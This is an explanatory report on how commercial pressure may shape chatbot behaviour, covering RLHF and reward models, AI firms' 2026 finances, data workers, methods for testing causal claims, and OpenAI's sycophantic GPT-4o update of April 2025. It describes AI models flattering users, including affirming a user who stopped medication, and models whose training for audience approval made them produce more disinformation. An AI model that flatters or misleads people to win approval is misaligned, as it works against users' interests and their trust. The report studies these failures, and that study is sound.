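# Commercial pressure on AI model behaviour and the labour of data work in AI firms

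## How chatbots are trained and how AI firms make money

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes its answers with a large language model, a program that repeatedly computes which fragment of text is likely to come next. The companies that make these chatbots, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decide how their models should behave. They also need users, revenue and investment, and must hold down costs. Commercial pressure is the influence of those needs on a firm's decisions. A design choice is any decision that changes how a model or chatbot behaves, such as the choice of a training signal, a content rule, a product feature or which version to release. People outside these firms do much of the labour behind the chatbots. They are paid to label text, write example answers and compare chatbot replies. This is called data work, and a data worker who scores or compares answers is a rater.

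Journalists, courts and worker groups have documented a good deal about commercial pressure on AI firms and the treatment of data workers. Determining whether either one changed a particular model's behaviour is harder, because it requires knowing at which step of production someone made a decision, what that person was trying to improve, and who did the work.

### From raw text to a chatbot

Training begins with pretraining. Engineers run a very large body of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Research managers choose the data and the size of the model, within a budget that executives set. Most of the human labour at this stage comes from the people who wrote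 the text, who did so for other purposes. Data workers may also label samples of the text to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as abusive or harmless, which then screens the rest. Commercial aims can influence pretraining through cost, since a bigger model costs more to train and run. They can also influence the choice of text, since a firm that sells to programmers has a reason to include more code.

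OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly detailed account of the later training steps, as the firm used them to update ChatGPT's models in the spring of 2025. OpenAI wrote it after releasing an update that was too sycophantic, meaning that the model was too inclined to flatter or agree with users even when this was untruthful or against their interests. The account covers one firm at one time, and other developers may order or weigh the steps differently.

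Supervised fine-tuning follows pretraining. Engineers train the base model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models, until it answers the same way. Staff at the AI firm specify what counts as ideal, and data workers write many of the human examples. Examples written by models cost less. The model also learns the style of the examples, including their warmth, length and readiness to refuse, so a firm that wanted a more engaging product could ask for more engaging examples at this stage.

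The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores each response, and engineers update the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which it says cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the firm's published rules, and whether users like them.

OpenAI acknowledges that the relative weight of the signals also shapes the result. Suppose a blunt, correct answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering, less accurate one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the blunt answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.66. If accuracy counts for only 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards it even though the individual ratings are the same.

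Researchers at the firm choose the signals and their weights, which is probably the most direct way a commercial aim could affect a model's manner. A signal for what users like helps engineers find bad answers and also helps the business keep its customers. A firm could add it for either reason, so its motive is hard to identify. OpenAI also tests many small training changes separately and then merges them into one update, which can make it hard to trace a behaviour back to any one of them.

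### How comparisons become scores

A model writes too many responses during reinforcement learning for people to score them all, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, following rater instructions, the written rules on which answers to score high or low. The reward model learns from many of these choices to give any answer a numerical score.

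The usual link between picks and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula yields 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so the model's prediction is that raters will pick A 73 times out of 100. Equal scores yield 50%, and a difference of 3 yields 95%. Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting it to maximise the probability it assigns to the raters' actual picks. If raters split evenly on pairs like this one, fitting shrinks the difference from 1 towards 0.

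Only the difference between the answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The formula also doesn't account for why raters chose an answer. If 60 out of 100 raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4 points in favour of flattery, whether they enjoyed the flattery, were in a hurry or were following instructions. Reinforcement learning then applies that gap repeatedly, so a slight preference among raters can grow into a strong habit in the chatbot.

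The usefulness of raters' choices depends on how managers run the rating. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of data annotation and interviewed ten researchers who had done such work. They distinguish labelling, evaluation (including choosing the better of two AI answers) and the production of new data, such as captions. Chatbot developers need all three, because they use labels to train classifiers, evaluations to train reward models and written answers for fine-tuning. The researchers found that quality depends on decisions about how to design the task, manage the workers, check and improve quality, and settle disagreements, which teams often leave undocumented.

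Harvey and colleagues also warn against the most common quality check, agreement among workers. Workers who share a false assumption, or who misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, can agree perfectly and still be wrong. In chatbot training, a high rate of agreement among raters may show only that they follow their instructions consistently, and those instructions could still favour the wrong answers. For matters of preference, agreement may not be a meaningful measure. The ten interviewees all held research roles in North America, so the study provides little evidence about conditions at the large outsourcing companies.

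Commercial aims could affect the rating step if the instructions tell raters to favour a pleasing tone, or if the budget leaves raters too little time to check facts. Firms can also collect ratings from users, without pay or instructions, as OpenAI does with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI added a reward signal from those buttons in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a version that flattered users.

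### Rules, tests and release

Alongside the training runs, policy staff write content rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how the firm wants its models to behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. A rule affects a model only once someone builds it into the rater instructions, a reward signal, or a classifier that blocks certain text. Commercial aims can conflict over how strict the rules should be. Looser rules on romance or violence may attract some consumers, while a bank or school choosing a chatbot will probably want strict ones.

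The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the firm places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Staff write it and can change it within hours, without training the model or using raters. OpenAI did this to limit the effects of its GPT-4o update. A firm could just as quickly tell the chatbot to recommend a product or to end each answer with a question that keeps the user talking.

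Before release a candidate model goes through tests. OpenAI described several kinds:

- offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding, chat and personality
- spot checks by in-house experts who talk to the model at length, known inside the firm as "vibe checks"
- safety evaluations, plus attacks by internal and external testers on the most advanced models and on risky new products
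- A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the firm compares their behaviour with that of other users

Managers decide which of these results can stop a launch, and that decision can matter more than the tests themselves. In May 2025, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches. It committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to block a launch in future.

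A/B tests come closest to the firm's commercial interests. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Usage patterns overlap with engagement (how much and how often people use a product), which investors and advertisers also ask about. A short test can detect that people enjoy a new version, but it is poorly suited to detecting bad advice, because users may not learn that the advice was bad until months later, if ever. Managers make the final decision to release, delay or drop the model, knowing both the test results and what competitors are about to launch.

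### Where the money comes from

AI firms get their money from subscriptions, sales to businesses and developers, advertising and investment, in proportions that vary widely between firms. The sums in 2026 are large, and some firms are also making large losses. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects press reports on what OpenAI told its investors about the third quarter. Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its stock market listing, as summarised for Fortune in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from its quarterly earnings report, as relayed in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

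| Firm, July to September 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10bn | loss of $10.9bn (adjusted) | Dina |
| Anthropic | $17bn | loss of $567m; a profit margin of 15% when adjusted | Nolan |
| Alphabet | $127.6bn | profit of $40.6bn | Xinhua |

OpenAI's adjusted margin was −109%, meaning it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. The margin improved from −150% in the previous quarter, but the loss in dollars was larger than that quarter's $10.1 billion. The revenue gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is less certain than it looks, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

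Net losses need even more care. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, on revenue of $33.2 billion. But $94 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment for financing agreements, not money spent. Reports of OpenAI's 2025 loss also differ. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives a net loss of about $38.5 billion, based on audited documents. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives $21 billion, which is the difference between $34 billion of spending and $13 billion of revenue. The smaller figure is the better guide to how hard a firm must chase income.

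Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. The firm earns money when people sign up and renew, and it pays for the computing power used to answer each question, so subscriptions do not in themselves give it an incentive to prolong conversations. The firm benefits from making a product that people would miss, which may be because they find it useful and may also be because they have grown attached to it.

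Businesses and developers have become the main customers, and they mostly pay by the amount of text the model processes. OpenAI's president said in November 2026 that the firm now earns most of its revenue from enterprise sales (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). At Anthropic, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). According to Anthropic's prospectus, its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

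Customers of this kind ought to push AI firms towards more reliable models. A company that uses a chatbot to write its software or answer its clients suffers the consequences of a wrong answer, can test rival models on its own tasks, and has little use for flattery. This argument is sound but incomplete, and the financial figures do not show whether it holds in practice. They do show pressure on prices. Anthropic put the effect of price reductions and contractual discounts at about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and cheaper answers can mean smaller models or fewer checks. Some business customers make companion apps or games, and want engagement as much as any consumer firm does. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers whom it later found to be breaking its usage policies, so enforcing those policies means losing some revenue.

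A firm that sells advertising benefits when people visit more often and stay longer, because it can show them more advertisements and learn more about what they might buy. OpenAI began to show advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and in August it said that they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about 2% of the roughly $50 billion annualised revenue figure it gave investors for the end of September. Meta and Alphabet, which are older firms, depend far more on advertising. Meta offers its chatbot free inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and earns nearly all its revenue from advertisements. Alphabet took $63.4 billion of its quarterly revenue from search and related services, which run on advertisements. Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to companies, brought in $30.7 billion, twice as much as a year before. Alphabet's chief executive said that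 the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users and that AI was also making people search more, so Google's chatbot can cover its costs without carrying advertisements.

Investment covers the gap between income and costs. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own listing until 2027. Investors at these prices are paying for future growth, which gives a firm reason to care about any number that suggests it, such as users, revenue or the share of people who come back each day.

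The firms have also committed much of the money in advance. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it due within twelve months. If its revenue stayed at the level of its latest quarter, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion in a year.

Some firms have legal structures intended to reduce commercial pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. This structure gives directors legal room to turn down revenue, but only their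 decisions can show how often they use it.

### From AI firm to worker

AI firms seldom employ raters and labellers directly. They contract with vendors, companies that hire or sign up data workers. Aapti Institute's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), published by the German development agency GIZ, describes two main kinds of vendor. Digital labour platforms such as Appen and Amazon Mechanical Turk hand out tasks online to people who work from wherever they are. Outsourcing companies such as Sama, CloudFactory and Teleperformance take on whole contracts. TELUS International and Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, also supply labelling and evaluation work. Scale AI owns Outlier as well, and Surge AI is another large supplier of raters.

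Data workers collect, clean and label material, then check the trained model's output for accuracy and safety. They repeat this process when people use the model in new ways. Synthetic data, which models generate in place of people, has not ended the need for this labour because people still have to validate it. Most of the workers live in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Latin America, where wages are lower. Aapti Institute puts the total number of data workers in the millions and describes low pay and weak protection as common, drawing on earlier studies and on consultations with workers, organisers, researchers and journalists.

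The size of individual vendors in 2026 is hard to establish because the supply chains are opaque, many workers have short-term contracts or are paid by the task, and a platform's number of registered accounts doesn't show how many people are working on a given day. The balance of power is clearer. According to Aapti Institute, the AI firms at the top of the chain set the contract terms, work standards and pay, and confidentiality agreements routinely keep workers from talking about their work.

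When an AI firm wants cheaper ratings, its vendor may shorten the time raters get for each task. Raters see the instructions and the two answers they are comparing, but not how much weight engineers later give their choice, or whether the engineers use it at all. The engineers see a file of choices and may not know how long the raters had to make them.

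## How to test a claim that commercial pressure shaped a model

No single group sees the whole process of making a chatbot, so anyone who claims that commercial pressure shaped a model usually has to combine evidence from several sources. In most such claims, the link between these pieces of evidence is weak. For example, a journalist may establish that a firm needed subscribers and that its chatbot flatters people, but leave readers to assume that the need caused the flattery.

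### The four links

The claim is a chain of four smaller claims:

1. Incentive: the firm stood to gain or save money from a certain kind of behaviour.
2. Decision: that prospect led someone at the firm to decide differently than they otherwise would have.
3. Change: the decision altered the training, the rules or the product.
4. Effect: the alteration produced the behaviour that people observed.

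Any link between commercial pressure and a model's behaviour can be missing even when the others are present. Executives can want more engagement and still give way to their safety staff. They can ask for a warmer tone without anyone building the request into a reward signal. Engineers can add a reward signal for user approval to a model that already flattered people.

In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, the MIT political scientist Van Evera gives journalists a reason to insist on seeing the steps between a cause and its effect. Van Evera says any explanation of a single event needs four things: a general law that is true, a cause that was present, the conditions under which the law operates, and the intermediate steps. The steps are necessary because most laws about human affairs hold only some of the time. Even if asteroid impacts do cause extinctions, someone who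 blames an asteroid for the end of the dinosaurs should be able to point to soot from the resulting fires in sediment of the right age. Similarly, even if firms in need of money tend to build engaging products, a given product may be an exception.

A commercial incentive is the easiest part of the claim to establish and the least informative, since nearly every AI firm needs users and money. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and that people trusted the flattering models more. It also argues that developers have little incentive to curb flattery, because flattery drives engagement. The argument is plausible, but the study measured models and their users, so it is not evidence of what any developer decided.

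Researchers can test whether a training choice affects a model's behaviour by making the change and observing the model. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to be warmer gave wrong answers more often, by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the prompt also included one of the user's beliefs. So a firm that trains for warmth, for whatever reason, can also get more errors and more agreement with users.

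Instructions have less predictable effects. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that lines like those firms put in system prompts, such as "user satisfaction is your primary metric", appeared to do nothing by themselves. This does not apply to incentives built into a task as real rewards or penalties. Direct orders can also work very well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models set to persuade shoppers used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored products 96 percentage points more often than for the alternatives. A reader of a leaked system prompt should therefore check what it tells the model to do, because an order to promote a product probably changes the answers, while a remark about how the firm measures success may not.

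### Intended, tolerated or selected by a metric

The claim that commercial pressure shaped a model can mean any of three things. It can mean that managers intended the behaviour and asked for it. It can mean that staff knew about the behaviour and the firm tolerated it because fixing it would have cost money or driven users away. Or it can mean that staff chose a metric such as retention, the share of users who keep coming back, kept whichever version scored best, and ended up with a behaviour that nobody had wanted.

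More than one version of the claim can be true of the same product. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines chatbots as a source of mental health support, treats warmth and humanlike cues as deliberate design choices, but suggests that flattery may emerge from training and then not be adequately addressed. The paper considers these features foreseeable either way, which may be enough to hold a firm responsible. An investigator still needs to distinguish the versions because each should leave different evidence.

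If managers intended the behaviour, there should be a request for it, perhaps in a product plan, the rater instructions or the example answers that data workers wrote. If they tolerated it, dated records should show a warning followed by a decision to carry on. If the behaviour emerged because the firm used a metric to choose between model versions, there may be neither a request nor a warning. The commercial motive then lies in the choice of metric, and the useful records are those showing which versions the firm compared and which score it used to choose between them. Failing to find an incriminating memo therefore counts against intention, but hardly at all against selection by a metric.

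El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, demonstrated the metric version in a laboratory. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two texts, and twenty simulated people, played by another language model, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the texts the majority chose. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. Finally, they used a separate model to look for harmful content, such as false claims about a product.

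Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts under the variant that used reasons. The trained model won 57.5% of its contests with the untrained one, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama, trained in the same way, also became more popular with the simulated audience, but its rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Because the same metric had opposite effects on the two models, it isn't safe to infer a model's behaviour from a metric without testing that model.

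The simulated audience is an obvious weakness. El and Zou addressed it for one task by showing real people pairs of sales pitches, one from the trained Llama and one from the untrained Llama. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. Misrepresentation rose slightly, from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. The experiment makes selection by a metric a credible explanation in general, but it cannot establish that this happened at any particular firm, where the models are much larger and engineers combine many reward signals.

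### Rival explanations

Other causes can produce the same behaviour. Five come up often, and each implies something that an investigator could look for:

- Technical accident: a bug, or several training changes that interacted in a way nobody foresaw. Internal messages from before the public noticed should show surprise, or no awareness at all.
- Users' real preferences: people like the behaviour and the firm supplied it. Raters with neutral instructions should pick it too.
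- An owner's beliefs: someone in control wants the chatbot to express certain views. The rule should survive even when it loses customers.
- Legal caution: the firm fears a lawsuit or a regulator. The change should come soon after a legal threat, and lawyers should appear in the correspondence.
- Copying a competitor: staff imitate a successful product without working out whether the feature pays. The copy should appear soon after the original and share its incidental details.

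These explanations can overlap with commercial pressure and with one another. Legal caution is partly about avoiding paying damages, and firms often copy competitors for fear of losing customers to them. In *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, Zaks (2017) argues that mutually exclusive explanations are very rare in social science, although the usual methods assume them. When Zaks reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, a colonial standoff between Britain and France in 1898, without that assumption, the same evidence supported new and sometimes contradictory conclusions.

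Users' preferences are the hardest alternative explanation to separate from commercial pressure, because a firm that wants people to come back will give them what they like. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions of AI flattery and found that people facing trauma, mental health struggles or isolation often sought out affirming answers. An investigator can separate the two explanations only when what users like is bad for them, by asking whether the firm had evidence of the harm and whether it kept the behaviour for commercial reasons.

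Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, suggest handling mixed causes by writing out graded alternatives rather than asking which of two motives was at work. The alternatives are almost entirely the first motive, mostly the first, both about equally, mostly the second, and almost entirely the second. It is hard to say exactly where "mostly" begins, but the exercise stops a writer from treating every sign of a commercial motive as proof that no other motive mattered.

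### What each kind of source can reach

Much of the evidence about AI firms is testimony. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that "source S stated X" as the evidence, and asking how likely that source would be to say X under each explanation. They give the example of a president's adviser who says that a pension reform passed because the president appealed to the public. The adviser would have every reason to say this if it were true, but would also have a strong reason to say it if the president's staff had bribed the legislature. The statement is therefore weak evidence against bribery, however well informed the adviser is.

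The table ranks the common kinds of source by how much they reveal about a firm's decisions, which are the hardest part of the chain to observe.

| Source | Links it can reach | What selection does | What motive does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated internal documents | All four, if they include test results | Leakers choose what to release, and may leave out the reply that overruled a proposal | Staff wrote for colleagues, but managers who expect lawsuits write carefully |
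| Court exhibits | The same as internal documents | Lawyers choose the most damaging pages, though the other side can add context | The lawyers want to win, but the writer of the document usually had no case in mind |
| Named insiders | Decision and change, for matters they took part in | People who left unhappily are more likely to talk | They risk their reputation if wrong, but may have a grudge or hold shares |
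| Anonymous insiders | Decision and change | Reporters choose whom to quote, and two articles may rest on one person | They can speak without reprisal, and can exaggerate without cost |
| Company post-mortems | Change and effect, seldom decision | The firm chooses which failures to explain and which facts to include | An accident sounds better than a choice, so admissions count for more than excuses |
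| Workers' testimony | Change, where it concerns rater instructions or time limits | Reporters mostly meet workers who have contact with unions or lawyers | Workers may want redress, and confidentiality agreements deter many from speaking |
| Outside tests of the model | Effect only | Striking results are easier to publish | Testers may favour the measure they invented |
| Complaints in lawsuits | None, since they contain only allegations | Lawyers include what helps their client | They write to win, though any documents they quote can later become exhibits |

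The ranking of these kinds of evidence depends on the question. For showing how a change affected the model's behaviour, a careful outside test is better evidence than a manager's memo, because the manager may be wrong about the effect. Worker testimony is often the best evidence on pay and hours, but a rater who says that the firm wanted the model to flatter users may be guessing at decisions made several companies up the contracting chain.

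Outside tests may also measure the wrong thing. Some tests of flattery count signs such as validation and positivity. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that these are also signs of what psychologists call conversational receptiveness, a way of engaging with other people's views that makes disagreements go better. On a popular set of moral-advice questions, the answers that scored as more sycophantic were also more receptive. A rising sycophancy score could therefore mean that a firm had made its chatbot better at disagreeing politely. Tests that compare a model's answers with known facts avoid this problem, but they don't cover personal advice, where there may be no agreed right answer.

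Users' reports are plentiful but hard to use as evidence. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 using search terms related to flattery, so the collection cannot show how common flattery was. In one comment, a user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, which fits poorly with OpenAI's own account of a flattering update in April. Other users, and a participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, thought the questions at the end of ChatGPT's answers were meant to increase engagement. They may be right, but they inferred the motive from the behaviour, so citing them as evidence of the motive is circular.

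### Process tracing

Political scientists face a similar problem when they try to explain a single war or reform that they cannot repeat. One of their methods is process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in the light of research questions and hypotheses. The evidence comes from inside the case and often concerns the order of events.

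Van Evera sorts tests of an explanation by how certain and how unique its predictions are. A prediction is certain if it must be true whenever the explanation is, and unique if no other explanation makes it.

A hoop test checks for something that must be true if an explanation is right, but could also be true if it is wrong. To be guilty, a murder suspect must have been in town on the day, but so were many other people. For a chatbot, the order of events is a good hoop test. If engineers added a reward signal in May and users were already complaining of flattery in March, the signal did not start the flattery. If the complaints began in June, the signal is still a possible cause, but so are most of the alternatives.

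A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that rival explanations would not predict, but that might not exist even if the claim is true. For example, a memo in which a manager approves a flattering version of a model because it will keep users would be hard to explain innocently. The absence of such a memo proves little, because managers may have made the decision in conversation. Collier notes that passing a smoking-gun test substantially weakens rival explanations, whereas passing a hoop test weakens them only somewhat.

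The strongest test for a chatbot would be an experiment in which the firm trained the same model twice, with and without the disputed reward signal, and compared the results. Either result would come close to settling whether the signal changed the model's behaviour, although it would not explain why the firm adopted the signal. Outsiders can seldom run this experiment because they lack the training data and the computing power.

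Most evidence is weaker than any of this, and Van Evera calls it a straw in the wind. For example, a quarterly loss is slightly more likely to precede a commercially driven decision than another kind, but it doesn't settle whether commercial pressure drove the decision.

Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, since the same evidence can count as a straw in the wind or a smoking gun depending on what the investigator already knows. Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories altogether. Evidence differs by degree, they argue, and the investigator should estimate how much more likely it is under one explanation than under a specific rival. This is Bayesian reasoning, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. The rule is

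odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the rival is true)

where P stands for probability. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose an invented firm, Fernhill, releases a chatbot update that praises users far more than the old version did. The claim is that managers chose the update because they expected it to improve retention. The rival explanation is that they chose it because it wrote better code, and nobody noticed the praise. An investigator with no reason to prefer either explanation starts with odds of 1:1.

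A former employee then testifies that the firm's metrics favoured the release. The investigator judges the probability of such testimony to be 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The second figure is as high as 0.4 because people tend to like praise, and usage may have risen whatever the managers were thinking. The testimony therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.4, or 2.

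Next, a court releases an authenticated memo in which a manager gives retention as the reason for the update. The investigator puts the probability of finding such a memo at only 0.3 even if the claim is true, since managers often don't write down their reasons and most memos never leave the firm. If the claim is false the probability is 0.02, because the manager would have had to misstate the reason. The memo multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.02, or 15. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the result is

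1 × 2 × 15 = 30

or odds of 30:1, a probability of about 97%.

A newspaper now runs an article quoting the same former employee. The investigator has already counted that testimony, and the article is about equally likely under both explanations, so its factor is 1 and the odds stay at 30:1. Someone who mistook the article for new evidence would double the odds to 60:1, and five such articles would take them to 960:1, even though all five repeat one person's testimony. If the former employee learned about the metrics only by reading the memo, the testimony itself adds almost nothing, and the odds are about 15:1, a probability of 94%.

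If a thorough search had turned up no memo, the odds would have fallen only from the 2:1 left by the testimony to about 1.4:1, because the chance of finding no memo is 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.98 if it is false. This makes the search a smoking-gun test, in which finding the memo strengthens the claim far more than failing to find it weakens the claim.

The result depends as much on the choice of rival explanation as on the evidence. Suppose the rival is that Fernhill's managers sincerely thought users valued warmth, and took retention as a sign of it. The probability that they would have written the same memo is perhaps 0.15, and the testimony about metrics is as likely as under the original claim. The memo's factor drops to 2, the testimony's to 1, and the odds to 2:1, or 67%. The memo, though strong evidence against an accident, is therefore rather weak evidence against a sincere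 wish to please.

Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, with each tenfold increase in the likelihood ratio adding 10. The testimony about Fernhill is worth 3 decibels and the memo nearly 12, about 15 in all. They suggest that evidence becomes decisive at roughly 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000:1. By that standard, they find that the political scientist Andrew Bennett's illustration of a smoking gun is too weak to qualify, because its probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05 give only 6 decibels.

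The numbers in such calculations are judgements, and Fairfield and Charman concede that assigning them involves a good deal of arbitrariness. *Understanding Bayesianism* defends the method against critics who question whether it is worth the trouble. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) welcomes a later book by Fairfield and Charman as the first comprehensive approach to the formal method. For claims about AI firms, the method is probably most useful for showing two people who disagree which estimate they disagree about, since nobody can measure how often managers write incriminating memos.

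The 97% in the first Fernhill calculation applies only to the decision link. Suppose the firm's incentive is certain and, if the earlier links hold in each case, there is a 97% chance that the firm made the decision, a 90% chance that the decision changed the training, and a 70% chance that the change produced the praise. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 61%. Further memos about retention could raise that to 63% at most, while an experiment showing conclusively that the training change produced the praise would raise it to 87%.

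## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained almost at once that the chatbot agreed with everything and called them geniuses. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes one of the more worrying exchanges, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

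Two detailed accounts of the episode rely on people inside the firm. OpenAI published its post-mortem on 2 May 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The accounts are not fully independent, since those employees had months to read the post-mortem before the article appeared. The article is therefore most useful where it goes beyond what OpenAI had already admitted or contradicts it.

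### How OpenAI chose HH

Engineers made many candidate versions of the update, each trained slightly differently, and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations. OpenAI then A/B tested these with some users. A version that staff came to call HH performed best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The post-mortem mentions "usage patterns" only in general terms and reports that the users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

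By then, OpenAI cared how often people returned to ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 the firm had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues had objected, asking why it mattered whether people used it. OpenAI does not dispute that it watches these numbers, and its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that people returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is a reasonable reading, but people also return to things that flatter them, and return rates cannot distinguish usefulness from flattery.

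Before the release, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did its own hands-on check. One member told the Times that the team found HH "off". It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether staff had identified the sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. If OpenAI is right, managers overrode a vague unease. But if the three employees are right, people inside the firm had already identified the exact fault, which would be evidence that the firm tolerated it. Both accounts could be partly true, because a complaint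 on Slack may never have reached the formal test results. OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

The firm's pre-release tests also included none for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers were therefore weighing good scores and happy users against the opinions of a few colleagues. OpenAI said that it launched the update because people who tried it had responded well, and that this was the wrong call. A firm has little reason to invent such an admission, so it is strong evidence that users' reactions decided the launch. It is weaker evidence of a commercial motive, because managers who sincerely took approval as a sign of quality would have made the same decision. Neither account names the person who authorised the release.

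### The return to GG

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to drop HH. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version, which had been released in late March and was called GG internally.

According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin said on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The system message may well have contributed to the flattery, but if it had been the whole problem, rewriting it should have been enough. OpenAI went on to remove the model and, in its post-mortem, traced the flattery to training.

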